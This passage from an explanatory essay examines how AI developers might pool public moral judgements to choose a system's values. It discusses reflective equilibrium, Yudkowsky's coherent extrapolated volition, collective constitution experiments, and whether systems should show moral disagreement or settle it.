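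In his later work, Rawls asked for agreement on much less. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reflective equilibrium explains, he hoped for an "overlapping consensus", in which people with different religions and moral theories accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. For example, Helen and Paul might both support a tax that pays for famine relief, Helen because she thinks we must rescue people and Paul because he thinks everyone owes a fair share. They would still disagree about whether Helen may buy the luxury with what remains after tax, but the state would not have to settle that.

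Baderin would first collect the public's judgements about particular cases, but not its principles, and then leave the reflection to a philosopher. People seldom have well-developed moral principles, and those they state often conflict with what they think about cases. In a study by Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols, people denied that anyone can deserve more because of lucky talents, but when they read about particular talented people, they tended to say those people did deserve more.

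Philosophers have principles to defend, which can influence how they judge a case. If a philosopher judges a case a certain way because she already accepts a principle, her judgement gives the principle no extra support. Baderin compares the public to independent coders who classify observations in an experiment without knowing what the experimenters hope to find. Using the public's judgements removes one common source of error, commitment to a theory, but not the influence of a shared upbringing. When people disagree about a case, Baderin would start from the majority's view and give it less weight the more disagreement there is. The philosopher may still reject that view in the end.

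Savulescu and colleagues also start from public judgements, collected in large surveys. They first screen out answers that depend on wording, order or mood, and check that the sample represents the population. Policymakers and other experts then compare the remaining judgements with the leading moral theories. A judgement gains support from every theory that agrees with it, and they drop any judgement that most reasonable theories reject.

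Savulescu and colleagues check preferences from the Moral Machine against three moral theories. Respondents preferred to spare women rather than men. But a utilitarian sees no reliable difference in well-being between the sexes, a Kantian forbids distinctions based on personal features, and a contractualist holds that someone who didn't know which sex she would be would want an equal chance of being spared. All three theories reject the preference, so Savulescu and colleagues discard it. The preference for sparing the young is harder to settle. Utilitarians accept it because young people have more life ahead of them, but the Kantian rule forbids it. Savulescu and colleagues say they have no "ready recipe" for widespread judgements that some theories support and others reject, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect what the public thinks.

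This procedure can remove a prejudice that nearly everyone shares, which no method of counting votes can do. But it does so by trusting certain theories more than the public. Savulescu and colleagues admit that the theories rest partly on the intuitions of a few philosophers, who may be unusual. They also say that a preference for saving one's own ethnic group should be ignored however strong it is. They are surely right, but this is their own moral judgement and does not come from the data.

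Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, wanted a machine to do the reflecting. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what people would want under better conditions, not on what they want now. According to a summary of the same title on LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, the system would predict what we would want if we had more knowledge, could think faster, had grown up further together, and were "more the people we wished we were". It would do this for all of humanity and look for where people's predicted wishes converge.

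Where they don't converge, the proposal gives the system nothing to act on. It could probably act on A, but not on C if Helen and Paul would still disagree about C after all this reflection. How much the system could do therefore depends on how much people would agree, and in Freivogel's simulations different starting points seldom led to the same equilibrium. A contribution to the forum discussion *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues that people differ more in their ideals than in how they handle everyday situations, so "the more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes". It suggests pooling people's wishes before extrapolating. That might produce more agreement, but it might also produce different conclusions, as the votes on A, B and C show.

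Even if everyone's predicted wishes converged, we would need some reason to think they had converged on the truth. A realist could say that knowing more and thinking faster removes errors, but extrapolation starts from people's present values, including the kind of person each of them wishes to be. Someone whose upbringing taught her to admire the wrong people would probably wish to be more like them.

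### How developers consult the public

AI developers have tried simpler methods. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a language model and vote on one another's proposals. The participants cast more than 38,000 votes on 1,127 statements. Software sorted them into two groups according to how they voted. The organizers kept statements with broad support in both groups and left out those that divided the groups, including ones about whether a model should put the common good before individual liberty. This resembles List and Pettit's solution, which is to accept only what a large majority supports. It has the same drawback, because the resulting rules did not settle the questions on which people disagreed most.

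In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey in which more than 1,000 people around the world ranked possible answers to sensitive requests. OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and found that the two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI decided case by case whether to change the Model Spec. The public could therefore draw attention to a conflict, but OpenAI decided how to resolve it, as philosophers or policymakers would under the proposals that leave reflection to them.

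A national programme in Singapore, co-led by Savulescu, applies collective reflective equilibrium to medicine, pandemics and AI, according to a job advertisement that Bauer (2026) posted on a philosophy blog in June. The programme was recruiting a researcher for its quantitative work.

Developers might even regard a language model as a poll already taken, since it has learned from the writing of a huge number of people. Neuman (2026) explores this idea in *Justice After Identity*. Rawls tried to make people impartial by asking them to forget who they are. A language model has no class, sex or nationality to forget, but it has learned how people of every kind argue, so Neuman asks whether it could offer a "view from everywhere". Neuman also notes that a model may sound impartial only because it averages the opinions in its training data or repeats the kind of language that its developers rewarded.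 Such a poll would also give more votes to people who wrote more, and none to those who wrote nothing.

### Should a system show the disagreement or settle it?

Neuman warns that a single moderate answer can hide that people fall into groups with incompatible values. In our example, nobody holds the average credences of 0.96, 0.52 and 0.52. Almost everyone is either sure that C is true or sure that it is false, but the averages make people look unsure about it.

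A system that showed the disagreement would let users see that about half the public thinks the luxury is permissible and half thinks it is wrong, along with each side's reasons. Averaging loses this information. It can also hide a minority view that may be right. If one citizen in a hundred thought slavery was unjust, that view would barely change the average, but showing it with its reasons would give the other citizens a chance to consider it.

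Duettmann (2023), in *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, doubts that people will ever converge on one morality and suggests preserving their disagreement by training many AI systems, each on a more coherent version of one person's values. The systems would cooperate and monitor one another, with boundaries between them. Helen's assistant would then give her money away, and Paul's would let him buy the luxury.

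This works as long as each person's choices mainly affect that person. But a driverless car must either swerve or carry straight on, and either choice can affect other people. Savulescu and colleagues describe a survey in which 76% of people said that cars should save as many lives as possible. Yet when people rated their willingness to buy a car on a scale up to 100, they gave 50 to one that protected them and their families, and only 19 to one that would sacrifice them. If every owner chose the settings, the roads would be more dangerous than almost everyone thinks they should be. The boundaries that Duettmann wants between systems would also need rules, and people would disagree about those.

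Declining to answer is not neutral either. If an assistant that manages someone's money does nothing because the public is divided about C, the money stays where it is and the distant child gets no help. So a system often has to act on one answer, but it doesn't have to hide that there was another. Courts issue a binding judgement and publish the dissenting opinions with it, and later courts sometimes adopt the dissent. A developer could likewise record which views it rejected and why, to make the decision easier to reverse.

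### A fair decision or a true one

People may pool moral judgements because they want a fair way to decide what to do when they disagree, or because they want to find out what is right.

A procedure can be fair without the truth presupposition. If Helen and Paul have to share one car and they toss a coin to choose its settings, the toss is fair whether or not either of them has any true moral beliefs. The same goes for a vote. David Estlund gives a reason based on fairness for letting everyone vote even if some people judge better than others. According to the encyclopedia's entry on jury theorems, he thinks we can't identify the better judges beyond reasonable doubt, so anyone we excluded could rightly object to being ruled by them. But we still need some moral judgements to decide what makes a procedure fair and who may take part. List and Pettit's theorem also applies here. Many of us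 take fairness to include treating all people alike and all questions alike, and no rule can always do both and give consistent answers.

Using pooled judgements to find out what is right does require the presupposition in Condorcet's theorem that each person is more likely to be right than wrong. Baderin sets political legitimacy aside and uses public judgements only as evidence of the truth, so Reeve could ask for a reason to trust them. Savulescu and colleagues want policies that are both legitimate and morally justified, and they accept that a popular policy may be legitimate without being justified. Neuman likewise points out that popularity does not make discrimination just.

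A developer who has consulted the public well can therefore say that a system's values were chosen fairly, but needs more evidence to say they are correct. If Polemarchus had put his definition of justice to a vote in Athens, he would probably have won, but he would still have had to answer Socrates' question about harming people. Letting enslaved people vote on slavery in a slave-owning city would have made the decision fairer, whatever they believed. It would probably also have made the decision better, because they knew things about slavery that the citizens had strong reasons to ignore.
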